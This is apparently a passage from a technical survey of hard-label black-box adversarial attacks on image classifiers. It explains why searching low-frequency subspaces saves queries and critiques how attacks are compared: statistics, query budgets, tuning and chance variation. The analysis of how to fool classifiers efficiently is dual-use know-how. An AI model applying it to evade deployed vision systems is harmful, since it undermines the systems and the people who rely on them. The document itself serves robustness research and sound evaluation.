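CGBA and CGBA-H also did much worse here than in the tests by Reza and colleagues, where their median distances for targeted attacks on ResNet-50 were about half and a third, respectively, of those in the table. HopSkipJumpAttack's median was almost identical in the two papers, so harder images or a more robust classifier are unlikely to fully explain the difference. The latent search does not improve on the earlier figure for CGBA-H (21.8) in this case.

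The latent search has a clearer advantage in visual similarity. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, Latent Geometric Chords averaged 0.96 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.73 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In untargeted attacks on ViT, Latent Geometric Chords had a slightly higher SSIM than CGBA (0.996 versus 0.993), although its mean l2 distance was nearly twice as large.

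These results depend on a pretrained autoencoder. The one in the main tests uses the VGG-16 architecture and was trained on ImageNet, as were the attacked classifiers. Training it requires no access to the attacked model, but it gives the attacker information about images beyond what the queries provide. The autoencoder does not seem to need exactly the same training data as the classifier. With the same autoencoder, the attack reached a median distance of 15.0 after 5,000 targeted queries on a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, compared with 38.5 for HopSkipJumpAttack. It also worked on photographs of faces. All of these are ordinary colour photographs, so the tests do not show how well the autoencoder would work for medical scans or other unfamiliar images.

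The choice of autoencoder also affects the results. With one based on ResNet-50, the mean distance in targeted attacks on ViT after 5,000 queries rose from 12.0 to 18.6. The median stayed at about 10.5, so the increase came mostly from a minority of images.

Targeted attacks may also need a model's scores and gradients to start. The attack takes a photograph of the target class, subtracts the detail that the autoencoder lost from the source image, and encodes the result. If the image decoded from this encoding does not receive the target label, the attack adjusts the latent vector for up to 50 steps to reduce a cross-entropy loss. This requires scores to compute the loss and gradients to adjust the vector, but the paper does not say which model supplies them. If it is the attacked classifier, those runs are no longer hard-label attacks. If it is a surrogate, the comparison with attacks that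 don't use one is unequal.

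## Why a reduced search space saves queries, and when it does not

The usual argument for searching only low frequencies is that each query gives an attack more information when there are fewer dimensions to search, and that the low-frequency subspace contains enough of the boundary's normal direction to be worth searching. The first premise follows from the geometry. The second depends on the images, the classifier and its training, and if it is false, searching fewer dimensions does not save queries.

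### The break-even point

Let d be the number of pixel values, m the number of dimensions in the subspace, and s the length of the unit normal's projection onto the subspace.

An attack that draws its offsets from the subspace can estimate only this projected part. The earlier accuracy formula for scored offsets applies to it with m in place of d, and multiplying by s² gives the accuracy relative to the full normal:

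E[cos²] = (s²/m) · (1 + (2/π)(q − 1)),

where q is the number of offsets. In the full space the first factor is 1/d. The subspace therefore gives a better estimate when s²/m is greater than 1/d, or

s > √(m/d).

The same condition applies to attacks that draw random planes, because the squared component of a random direction along the normal averages s²/m in the subspace and 1/d in the full space.

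The break-even share is 0.25 with the common setting of 9,408 dimensions out of 150,528, and 0.125 with 2,352 dimensions. A subspace chosen at random only just meets these thresholds, because on average it contains m/d of the normal's squared length, which makes s equal to √(m/d). Cutting the number of dimensions therefore saves nothing by itself. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove a version of the accuracy formula and make the same point about random subspaces.

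Above the break-even point, the number of offsets needed for a given accuracy falls by a factor of about s²d/m. If the 9,408 lowest frequencies contain half of the normal's squared length (s = 0.71), an attack needs about an eighth as many offsets. The estimate of the normal is still rough, since with 100 offsets its typical angle to the true normal only improves from 88.8° to 86.7°.

### A worked example

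The flat-boundary formula converts this accuracy into a distance. In the earlier example, the boundary is at distance D = 1 from the source image and the current point is at δ = 10. We again assume that the subspace has 9,408 dimensions and contains half of the normal's squared length. The table gives the new distance, assuming a perfect search within each plane. The query counts are typical figures for SurFree and CGBA.

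| Method | Queries | Pixel space | Low-frequency subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random plane | about 10 | 9.997 | 9.97 |
| Twelve random planes | about 120 | 9.96 | 9.70 |
| One plane from a normal estimated with 100 offsets | about 118 | 9.79 | 8.64 |

These values are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that the search space matters more than which of the two methods picks the planes. With about 120 queries, switching to the estimated normal in pixel space reduces the distance from 9.96 to 9.79, while keeping the random planes but moving them to the subspace reduces it to 9.70. Making both changes reduces it much more than either alone. The attack would need about 800 offsets to reach 8.64 in a single step in pixel space.

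Restricting the search to a subspace limits how small the final perturbation can get. On a flat boundary, steps within the subspace can't bring the perturbation much below D/s, which is 1.41 here, whereas an unrestricted attack can approach 1. With an unlimited budget, the unrestricted attack must therefore reach a smaller perturbation. But by the same formula, it would need well over 100,000 offsets to get down to 1.41, far beyond the budgets in most published comparisons.

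### How much of the normal the low frequencies contain

Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions contained a share of 0.5 of the gradient, and that the expected cosine with 100 offsets rose to about 0.06. The two figures match only if 0.5 is a share of the gradient's squared length, because half of the length would give a cosine of 0.04. The subspace is above the break-even share of 0.25 either way, and the predicted saving in queries is eightfold if the share refers to squared length and fourfold if it refers to length.

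The white-box tests by Guo and colleagues provide a second estimate of s. If the boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation inside a subspace is 1/s times as large as the smallest overall, so s is the size of the smallest overall perturbation divided by the size of the smallest one in the subspace.

| Coefficients | Break-even share | Share implied by the tests | Typical cosine from 100 offsets |
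|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2,352 | 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 588 | 0.0625 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The share for 588 coefficients is probably too high, because the average leaves out the images on which the attack failed. Even so, both subspaces are far above break-even. The smaller one gives a more accurate estimate, but its final distance cannot fall below about 2.4 times the smallest possible, compared with 1.6 times for the larger one.

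There should therefore be a best size for the subspace, and *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that one exists. The analysis also covers curved boundaries and nonlinear maps from the small space to the image, such as a generative network. In the simplest case, with a flat boundary and a linear map, the best cosine an attack can reach with any number of offsets is s. The estimate depends on m and s, and it also improves if the map stretches the small space more along the true gradient than in other directions.

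Their attack finds a good size by trial, starting with coarse patterns, for example 7×7, and trying a finer scale as long as the average distance on a set of validation images after 1,000 queries keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scale was fairly stable across classifiers and datasets, while Guo and colleagues found that it differed from image to image. Both can be true, since the scale that works best on average may be stable even if the best scale varies between images.

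One of Guo and colleagues' observations is the reverse of what the flat-boundary argument predicts. In their version of the Boundary Attack, runs that searched a larger share of the frequencies shrank the perturbation quickly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled, while runs that searched a smaller share were slower but eventually reached low errors. Their curves average the squared error over 1,000 images, so a few difficult images could strongly affect them, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the formula for choosing the size of the search space.

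### One attack in four search spaces

The Triangle Attack shows the most striking gain from low frequencies. Wang and colleagues ran it on ResNet-18 in four versions, each with 1,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates in percent, with HopSkipJumpAttack for comparison.

| Attack and search space | RMSE 0.1 | RMSE 0.05 | RMSE 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack, pixel values | 39.5 | 17.5 | 3.0 |
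| Triangle Attack, directions drawn in frequency space, triangles built in pixel space | 97.5 | 73.0 | 22.5 |
| Triangle Attack, all frequencies | 98.5 | 85.0 | 25.5 |
| Triangle Attack, lowest 10% of frequencies | 100.0 | 94.0 | 51.5 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, pixel values | 83.0 | 51.0 | 12.5 |

In pixel space, the triangle rule did much worse than HopSkipJumpAttack, which is two years older.

The gain can't come only from having fewer dimensions, because the version that uses all frequencies has as many dimensions as the pixel version. At an RMSE of 0.05, switching from pixels to frequencies adds 67.5 percentage points, and restricting the search to low frequencies adds only another 9. At an RMSE of 0.01, the switch adds 22.5 points and the restriction adds another 26.

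The first change has a large effect even though the DCT preserves lengths and angles. It would have no effect if each random direction mixed all the coordinates evenly, but Wang and colleagues set the dimension of each random line to 3, which probably means that a direction combines only three coordinates. Such a direction changes three pixel values in pixel space, whereas in frequency space it adds three waves that each extend across the whole image.

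The average squared component along the normal is 1/d in both cases, but the spread can differ greatly. If a fairly small number of waves account for much of the normal, a few directions have a large component along it and most have almost none. That would suit the Triangle Attack, which needs planes that allow a large turn and quickly abandons the rest. If this is right, part of the benefit comes from choosing coordinates in which the normal is concentrated, whatever their frequency.

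The second version in the table, which builds the triangles in pixel space instead of frequency space, lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 73.0% at an RMSE of 0.05. That change should not affect the result, and with 200 photographs a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. The two programs probably differed in some other way, such as in how they handled pixel values outside the valid range.

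### Gains for attacks that estimate a direction

QEBA provides a cleaner test, because it is HopSkipJumpAttack with offsets from a subspace. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. They compared the full space with three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions, and the table gives success rates in percent. (An RMSE of 0.032 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 12.3.)

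| RMSE threshold | Queries | Full space | Small images enlarged | Low frequencies | Main components of surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 5,000 | 16 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
| 0.032 | 10,000 | 50 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| 0.032 | 20,000 | 84 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 28 | 70 | 66 | 68 |

All three subspaces reduced the number of queries needed, roughly twofold. At the strict threshold, for example, the low-frequency version succeeded on 30% of pairs with 10,000 queries, and the full-space version on 28% with 20,000. The formula predicts a much larger saving, fourfold or eightfold, from Li and colleagues' own measurements.

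The subspace built from surrogate gradients did no better than the other two, although in theory it should have an advantage. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients are too few to find the main components of a 150,528-dimensional space. The surrogates' gradients may also differ too much from those of the attacked network.

Xu and colleagues tested the restriction on the ray-search attack ARS-OPT, using random vectors from the full space and from a subspace of 3×56×56 = 9,408 dimensions. For Inception-v4, the 299×299-pixel images have 268,203 values, so the break-even share is only 0.19. The table gives mean l2 distances over 1,000 images in untargeted attacks. The versions with surrogates are called PARS-OPT.

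| Surrogate models | Random vectors from | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | full space | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
| none | subspace | 25.02 | 10.38 | 3.92 |
| one | full space | 14.02 | 6.31 | 3.82 |
| one | subspace | 19.55 | 7.82 | 3.54 |
| two | full space | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.05 |
| two | subspace | 20.52 | 7.25 | 3.45 |

Without surrogates, the restricted attack did about as well after 2,000 queries as the unrestricted one did after 4,000. The saving is again about twofold, although this attack works quite differently from QEBA.

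The flat-boundary formula therefore seems to overstate the saving, though it correctly predicts that there is one. Curvature is one possible reason. If many of the strongly curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found are low-frequency, the attack moves in directions where the flat approximation is least accurate.

The restricted attack shows no sign of stalling within these budgets. Its distance was 46% smaller than the unrestricted attack's at 2,000 queries and 58% smaller at 10,000. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, its distance was 10% smaller at 2,000 queries (59.15 versus 65.53) and 42% smaller at 20,000 (7.38 versus 12.69). This agrees with the calculation that the limit on the final distance matters only with much larger budgets.

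### When the attacker has surrogates

With two surrogates, the restriction roughly doubles the mean distance after 2,000 untargeted queries, from 9.91 to 20.52, and the distance is still larger than without the restriction after 10,000. With one surrogate, the restricted attack has a larger distance at first, matches the unrestricted attack at about 8,000 queries and ends with a slightly smaller distance.

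The subspace helps less here because the surrogate already supplies nearly all of the attack's information about the gradient's direction. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient, adding 200 random vectors from the full space of a 224×224 image raises the cosine of the combined estimate to about 0.301. Drawing those vectors from a subspace that contains half of the true gradient's squared length raises it to about 0.310.

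By this reasoning the restriction should still help a little, so the loss needs another explanation. Adding two surrogates reduced the distance at 2,000 queries from 46.60 to 9.91 in the full space, but only from 25.02 to 20.52 in the subspace. The surrogates seem to have helped much less in the subspace, possibly because the program also removed the high frequencies from their gradients, or because its step lengths suited only the full space.

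The quality of the surrogate also matters. ResNet-50 is a poor surrogate for a Swin Transformer, and when Xu and colleagues used it alone, the restricted attack was ahead after 10,000 queries (4.31 versus 5.01). When they added ConViT, the restricted attack was behind (3.85 versus 3.23).

In targeted attacks, where surrogates are less useful, restricting the search to the subspace eventually gives better results, even with two surrogates. On Inception-v4, the restricted version was behind after 2,000 queries (55.28 versus 43.91, where lower is better), moved ahead between 6,000 and 8,000, and reached 8.33 after 20,000, compared with 12.32 for the full-space version. An attacker with good surrogates might therefore do best by searching the full space first and the subspace later, though the comparison doesn't include such a switch.

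### Which frequencies change the label

The second premise concerns the classifiers. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added single-frequency waves of a fixed l2 size to test images and measured how often networks misclassified them. Networks with ordinary training were highly sensitive to every frequency except the very lowest. On ImageNet, a well-chosen wave with an l2 size of 15.7 cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to below 30%.

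This is compatible with the case for low frequencies, because "low" refers to different ranges. The ImageNet test used waves with up to 31 cycles across the image in each direction. The 56×56 corner of the DCT contains waves with up to 27.5 cycles, so it covers most of the same range. The waves to which the network is insensitive are a small group at the bottom of that range, so a subspace of this size consists mostly of waves to which it is sensitive. A much smaller subspace could contain mainly the insensitive ones.

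High frequencies carry information too. Yin and colleagues trained networks on filtered ImageNet photographs and found that accuracy stayed above 30% when the images looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% when only fine detail remained, so faint that a person could hardly see it. If a network uses both kinds of information, the normal to its decision boundary will have both low-frequency and high-frequency components. This fits the finding that low frequencies contain a good part of the normal but not all of it.

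In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether low frequencies matter or any small subspace would do. They ran a white-box attack on ImageNet classifiers, confining its perturbations to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency coefficients. The low-frequency version always did best. This supports the second premise, since random frequencies are the break-even case.

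On a network with ordinary training, however, the low-frequency attack did worse than the same attack without the restriction, as expected from the two premises. A white-box attack computes the gradient exactly, so it gains nothing from a smaller space and loses the part of the gradient outside that space. For an ordinary network, the restriction helps only when the attacker has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of queries.

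### Small images

The premise looks much weaker on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels. Yin and colleagues report that the perturbations a white-box attack (PGD) found on an ordinary network were spread evenly across frequencies. If the normal is spread the same way, the lowest sixteenth of the frequencies contains a sixteenth of its squared length. That is the break-even point, so restricting the search to those frequencies would save no queries.

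Sharma and colleagues also found that the benefits of low frequencies on ImageNet did not carry over to CIFAR-10. They attribute this to small images having a narrower range of frequencies than larger photographs. The smallest low-frequency block in their ImageNet tests was 32×32, which would cover an entire CIFAR-10 image.

Even if the subspace contained the whole normal, the estimate of the normal would have a large error. With 40 offsets in a 192-dimensional CIFAR-10 subspace, the accuracy formula gives an angle of at least 68° between the estimate and the true normal. Sun used a subspace of this size and measured large errors within the search plane.

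### Adversarially trained networks and transformers

Adversarial training shifts a network's weaknesses toward low frequencies. In Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it made the network much more robust to high-frequency waves but slightly less robust to those of the lowest frequencies. When noise was confined to the lowest few frequencies, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. The perturbations PGD found on it were also concentrated in low frequencies. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports a similar shift on ImageNet, where perturbations found on an adversarially trained network had more low-frequency energy than those found on an ordinary one.

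A low-frequency subspace should therefore contain more of the normal on such networks and save more queries. Sharma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the low-frequency version of their white-box attack beat the unrestricted version when both took a single step. With ten steps, it was better in targeted attacks and about equal in untargeted ones. Filtering the image before classification added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations, and a trained denoiser that had won a 2017 defence competition added none.

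These experiments used gradients, so they show which frequencies the networks are vulnerable to but don't measure how many queries a hard-label attack would save. On CIFAR-10, the likely saving also depends on how the network was trained. An ordinary network's weaknesses are spread evenly across frequencies, which suggests that a subspace would save no queries. In an adversarially trained network they are concentrated, which suggests that a subspace could help even with small images.

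The evidence on transformers is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the subspace reduced ARS-OPT's untargeted distance at 2,000 queries by 46% on Inception-v4 and by 45% on the Swin Transformer. QEBA's distance was 63% lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's on Inception-v4 (16.54 versus 44.53), but only 32% lower on Swin (31.11 versus 45.86). Inception-v4 takes larger images, so a subspace of the same size removes more of its search space, which could explain part of the gap between the two models.

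Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used the frequencies in a network's gradient to measure its sensitivity. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A subspace that works well on one convolutional network may therefore work poorly on a transformer or a network trained on other images.

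### Are smooth perturbations easier to see?

In a comparison at equal l2 distance, a faint smooth pattern and fine pixel noise count as equally large changes, but a person may not see them that way. Human vision is most sensitive to patterns with a few cycles per degree of visual angle. If a 224×224 image spans 10 degrees, the finest horizontal or vertical waves in the 56×56 corner have just under 3 cycles per degree, close to that peak. Pixel noise extends to about 11 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is lower. A low-frequency perturbation should therefore often be easier to see than pixel noise of the same l2 size.

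Sharma and colleagues found that, under an l-infinity limit of 16 steps on the 0–255 scale, people could see the low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones. Their comparison fixed the largest change to any pixel value rather than the l2 distance, so it does not show whether the same is true of l2 attacks.

When perturbations are small, the difference may not matter. Guo and colleagues saw no visible change in their example images from either version of the Boundary Attack on an undefended network, where success meant an l2 distance of at most 12.3. At larger thresholds, such as an RMSE of 0.05, an attack that succeeds sooner by using smooth patterns may produce an image that looks more altered than one from a slower attack that meets the same threshold.

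## Comparing attacks at the same query budget

Researchers usually compare hard-label attacks by giving each one the same number of queries per image and measuring how close its adversarial image is to the source image. The resulting ranking can change with the statistic, the budget, the classifier and the settings. Published results for the same attack on the same type of network can differ by half or more.

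### What the usual statistics measure

Maho and colleagues define an attack's distance after k queries as the distance from the source image to the closest adversarial image the attack has submitted. Papers report either the mean or median of this distance at a few fixed budgets, or the success rate, which is the share of images for which the distance falls below a threshold. They often report the success rate with the mean or median number of queries needed to reach the threshold.

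Which attack is better can depend on which of these statistics is used. Suppose attacks A and B each get 2,000 queries on five hypothetical images. The table gives their final distances and, in brackets, the number of queries each took to get below a distance of 10.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (200) | 6 (300) |
| 2 | 3 (300) | 6 (400) |
| 3 | 4 (400) | 7 (500) |
| 4 | 14 (never) | 8 (900) |
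| 5 | 27 (never) | 8 (1,400) |

| Statistic | Attack A | Attack B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 10 | 7 | B |
| Median distance | 4 | 7 | A |
| Success rate below 5 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Success rate below 10 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Mean queries to get below 10, successes only | 300 | 700 | A |
| Mean queries, counting each failure as 2,000 | 980 | 700 | B |

Attack A does very well on three images and badly on two. The mean gives those two a lot of weight, while the median would stay at 4 even if A had failed on them completely. The success rate depends on the threshold. Averaging queries over only the successes favours A because it leaves out the two images on which A failed, which also took B the longest.

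To measure a classifier's robustness, an evaluator can run both attacks and keep the smaller distance for each image. The distances are then 2, 3, 4, 8 and 8, and their mean of 5 is lower than the mean for either attack alone. Running the second attack takes another 2,000 queries per image.

A few papers summarise the whole run in one number. Reza and colleagues compute the area under the curve of median distance against queries, so a smaller area means faster progress. The area depends mostly on the later part of the run, as does the total that Duwe and colleagues used. On ResNet-50, the Triangle Attack has a larger area than HopSkipJumpAttack (107,080 versus 86,531), although its median distance after 1,000 queries was less than half that of HopSkipJumpAttack.

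An error in such a number is also hard to notice. The area for GeoDA on ResNet-50 is 129,362, the largest of the untargeted attacks. But GeoDA's published medians from 1,000 to 20,000 queries account for only about 60,000 of that, so its median would have to average about 70 over the first 1,000 queries. The same calculation for VGG-16 gives about 12, so the ResNet-50 area is probably wrong.

### The order changes with the budget and the classifier

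Xu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to test eleven attacks that use no surrogate model, counting the two versions of ARS-OPT separately. The table shows mean l2 distances for six of these attacks in the untargeted setting, with each attack's rank among the eleven in brackets.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
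|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA-H | 15.1 (1) | 4.1 (3) | 29.2 (2) | 7.8 (4) |
| GeoDA | 20.1 (3) | 9.7 (7) | 36.9 (5) | 19.1 (11) |
| SurFree | 38.5 (5) | 13.8 (11) | 34.3 (4) | 13.1 (8) |
| AHA | 42.1 (6) | 8.5 (4) | 46.8 (9) | 17.0 (10) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.5 (9) | 11.7 (9) | 45.9 (7) | 10.6 (7) |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 (11) | 8.8 (5) | 53.4 (11) | 9.9 (5) |

On Inception-v4, SurFree beats HopSkipJumpAttack at 2,000 queries (38.5 versus 44.5), practically ties with it at 4,000 (26.35 versus 26.31) and loses to it at 10,000 (13.8 versus 11.7). Between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, SurFree and Sign-OPT swap ranks, with SurFree falling from fifth to last. Reporting only one of these budgets would therefore be misleading about both attacks.

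The choice of classifier can affect how attacks rank as much as the query budget does. At 10,000 queries, GeoDA is ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack on Inception-v4 but well behind it on the Swin Transformer, and AHA ranks fourth on one network and tenth on the other.

Small differences in the budget can matter too, because attacks that estimate a normal improve only in bursts. Maho and colleagues found that the plateaus between bursts remain visible after averaging over 350 images, since each attack schedules its estimates at the same query counts for every image. They note that the plateaus don't show in earlier papers' plots, which put distance against iterations instead of queries. With the settings that Rahmati and colleagues chose, GeoDA's tenth iteration runs from roughly query 3,500 to query 5,000. A comparison at 5,000 queries would include the improvement from that iteration, while one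 at 4,900 would still use the result from about query 3,500.

### The search space as a hidden setting

Xu and colleagues mark SurFree and GeoDA as run without dimension reduction, although both attacks have low-frequency versions. By default, SurFree draws its directions from half the coefficients of an 8×8 block DCT. In tests by Maho and colleagues on ResNet-18, this setting gave a mean distance of 10.2 after 1,000 queries, compared with 17.2 in pixel space.

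Reza and colleagues ran SurFree and HopSkipJumpAttack with their low-frequency defaults, and SurFree did better at every budget on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. SurFree's fall to last place on Inception-v4 may therefore be due more to the search space than to its step rule, although the two tests also used different classifiers and statistics.

The search space does not seem to explain GeoDA's decline. At 10,000 queries, GeoDA had fallen behind HopSkipJumpAttack on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, even with its low-frequency default. This fits Rahmati and colleagues' results, in which the low-frequency version reduced GeoDA's median by 31% at 1,000 queries but only 5% at 20,000.

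Running every attack in the full space is a reasonable way to compare step rules. Xu and colleagues test their ARS-OPT both with and without restricting the search space, but comparing the restricted version with full-space SurFree mixes the effect of the step rule with that of the search space.

### Starting images, image sizes and thresholds

An attack that starts closer to the source image has less distance to cover, so Maho and colleagues gave every attack the same first adversarial image. Many comparisons of targeted attacks likewise start every attack from the same photograph of the target class, but the choice of target class also affects the results. Xu and colleagues use the next class in ImageNet's list, which often places related classes, such as dog breeds, side by side. A similar class is probably easier to reach than a random one, so their targeted distances are not directly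 comparable with those from random pairs of photographs.

The queries used to find the starting point should count toward the budget. For a targeted attack by Reza and colleagues, the first binary search took about 20 queries, which is 2% of a budget of 1,000 but 20% of a budget of 100. They also counted the queries used to screen 50 photographs. Leaving such queries out would make it look as if an attack had made its early progress without using any.

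The same average change per pixel gives a larger l2 distance on a larger image, which affects comparisons between classifiers. Inception-v4 takes images of 299×299 pixels and Swin takes 224×224. After 10,000 untargeted queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's mean l2 distance was 11.65 on Inception-v4 and 10.64 on Swin. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, gives a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.022 for Inception-v4 and 0.027 for Swin. Swin therefore looks slightly easier to attack by l2 distance, but Inception-v4 looks easier by RMSE. For success rates, Xu and colleagues account for image size by setting the l2 threshold at √(0.001d). This is an RMSE of 0.032 at any size, or an l2 distance of 16.4 for Inception-v4 and 12.3 for Swin.

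Changing only the threshold can reverse the ranking of attacks. The table gives the success rates that Maho and colleagues measured on ResNet-18 after 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Distance 30 | Distance 10 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 88% | 23% | 9% |
| QEBA | 88% | 46% | 30% |
| GeoDA | 93% | 52% | 21% |
| SurFree | 96% | 57% | 31% |

GeoDA succeeds more often than QEBA at the two looser distance thresholds but less often at the strictest. HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA are tied at a distance of 30, but QEBA succeeds more than three times as often at a distance of 5. Maho and colleagues also plot success rate against distance, which avoids having to pick a threshold.

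### Tuning

Authors know their own attack best and have more reason to tune it than to tune competing attacks. Tuning can have a large effect. When Reza and colleagues varied only the size of CGBA's search space, its median after 1,000 queries ranged from 4.72 to 10.49. In their main comparison, they reduced each side by a factor of 4, although a factor of 8 did better at 1,000 queries, so they did not give CGBA its best setting for short attacks. They ran SurFree and GeoDA with the default settings from those attacks' papers.

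Their test of search-space sizes also appears to mix two sets of images. It used 100 randomly chosen photographs, but the results for SurFree's default setting match those from the main test on 1,000 photographs to two decimal places at all four budgets, so they were probably copied from there. If so, the finding that this setting suits SurFree best is based on comparing results from different images.

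Tuning an attack on the test images gives it a further advantage, because some of the gain may come from fitting those images. Rahmati and colleagues avoided this by choosing GeoDA's query schedule on ten separate photographs. The fairest procedure is to tune every attack with the same effort on images outside the test set.

Attacks with the same query budget can have different running times. On ResNet-18, Maho and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds per image for 1,000 queries of HopSkipJumpAttack, 7.8 for SurFree, 9.6 for GeoDA and 9.8 for QEBA. The order could change on hardware that processes many images at once. GeoDA used 20,000 queries in 14 iterations, compared with 42 for HopSkipJumpAttack, so it can submit larger batches. Counting queries also gives every query the same weight, which *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* disputes for systems that penalise suspicious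 inputs.

### How much could be chance

Test images are a sample, and another sample would give slightly different results. If an attack's true success rate is p, the rate measured on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a true rate of 50% and 200 images, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of samples would give a rate within two standard errors, or between roughly 43% and 57%.

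| True success rate | Standard error, 200 images | Standard error, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

If researchers tested two attacks on separate sets of 200 images, the difference between two success rates near 50% would have a standard error of 5 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

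Most papers test all attacks on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds say anything about the difference. Let b be the number on which only attack A succeeds and c the number on which only attack B does. The difference in success rate is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose attack A succeeds on 100 of 200 images and attack B on 90. Let b be the number of images on which only A succeeds, and c the number on which only B does. If b = 12 and c = 2, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the difference of 5 points is unlikely to be chance. If b = 40 and c = 30, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the same difference could easily be chance. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case they are looking at unless the paper also reports b and c.

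The first case may be closer to practice. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench*, a large benchmark of black-box attacks, that some images are hard for every attack they tested, largely because those images lie far from the decision boundary. If attacks tend to fail on the same images, b and c are small and comparisons on shared images are fairly precise.

Medians also vary between samples. Reza and colleagues ran CGBA with the same search-space setting on 1,000 photographs and on the smaller sample of 100, apparently against the same network. The medians after 1,000 queries were 6.03 and 5.29, a difference of 12%. Many attacks also draw random directions, so two runs on one image can end at different distances. Repeating each attack with several random seeds would separate this variation from differences between images.

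### One attack in four papers

HopSkipJumpAttack is a common baseline, so several papers report its results on ResNet-50. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks on ImageNet images.

| Measured by | Photographs | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Reza and colleagues | 1,000 | 13.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
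| Rahmati and colleagues | 350 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| *Latent Geometric Chords* | 200 | – | 5.8 | – |

Reza et al. and Rahmati et al. report distances within 10% of each other at all three budgets. The two papers share two authors, who may have reused code or model weights. Chen et al., who designed the attack, measured distances about a third smaller at 1,000 queries and less than half as large at 20,000.

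Chance could explain only part of the gap between 9.8 and 13.4. The success rates that Maho and colleagues measured on ResNet-18 give a rough idea of how much distances vary between images. With that much variation, a median over 100 photographs has a standard error of about 10%, and the gap is much larger than that.

Some of the remaining gap is probably due to differences in trained weights, since the name "ResNet-50" covers several sets of them. Differences in the starting image, in image preprocessing, and in the attack code after it was ported to another software library may also contribute. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

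These discrepancies are as large as many reported improvements. An attack that reached a median of 12 after 1,000 queries would beat HopSkipJumpAttack as measured by Reza and colleagues or by Rahmati and colleagues, but lose to it as measured by Chen and colleagues. Researchers should therefore compare a new attack with a baseline run on the same images and weights, and check that the baseline comes close to its originally published results. If it does much worse, they should find out why before claiming an improvement.

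### Independent comparisons

The 2021 survey *Back in Black*, by Mahmood and colleagues, gathered results for 20 black-box attacks from the original papers and explained why many of them could not be compared. It describes each paper's definition of success by whether it requires a wrong label, limits the number of queries, and limits the perturbation. Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same conditions with the same limits.

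Their example is a pair of score-based attacks on Inception-v3. The published success rates were 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, but only Square Attack's rate was measured with a limit on perturbation size. Without such a limit, an attack can succeed on almost any image by changing it enough.

Mahmood and colleagues are less careful when they write that SurFree can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. In tests by Maho and colleagues, SurFree came within a distance of 30 on 90% of images at that budget, but within 5 on only 23%.

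Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks themselves, putting 29 query-based attacks, both score-based and hard-label, into one codebase. It divides each attack into the same steps: choosing a start, querying, generating a perturbation and deciding whether to accept it. They tested targeted and untargeted attacks under the l2 and l-infinity norms on six networks trained on CIFAR-10 and eight trained on ImageNet, including five with adversarial training. On ImageNet they used 1,000 photographs, one from each class. They repeated tests on five such sets, drawn at random, and concluded that such a set is varied enough to give reliable results.

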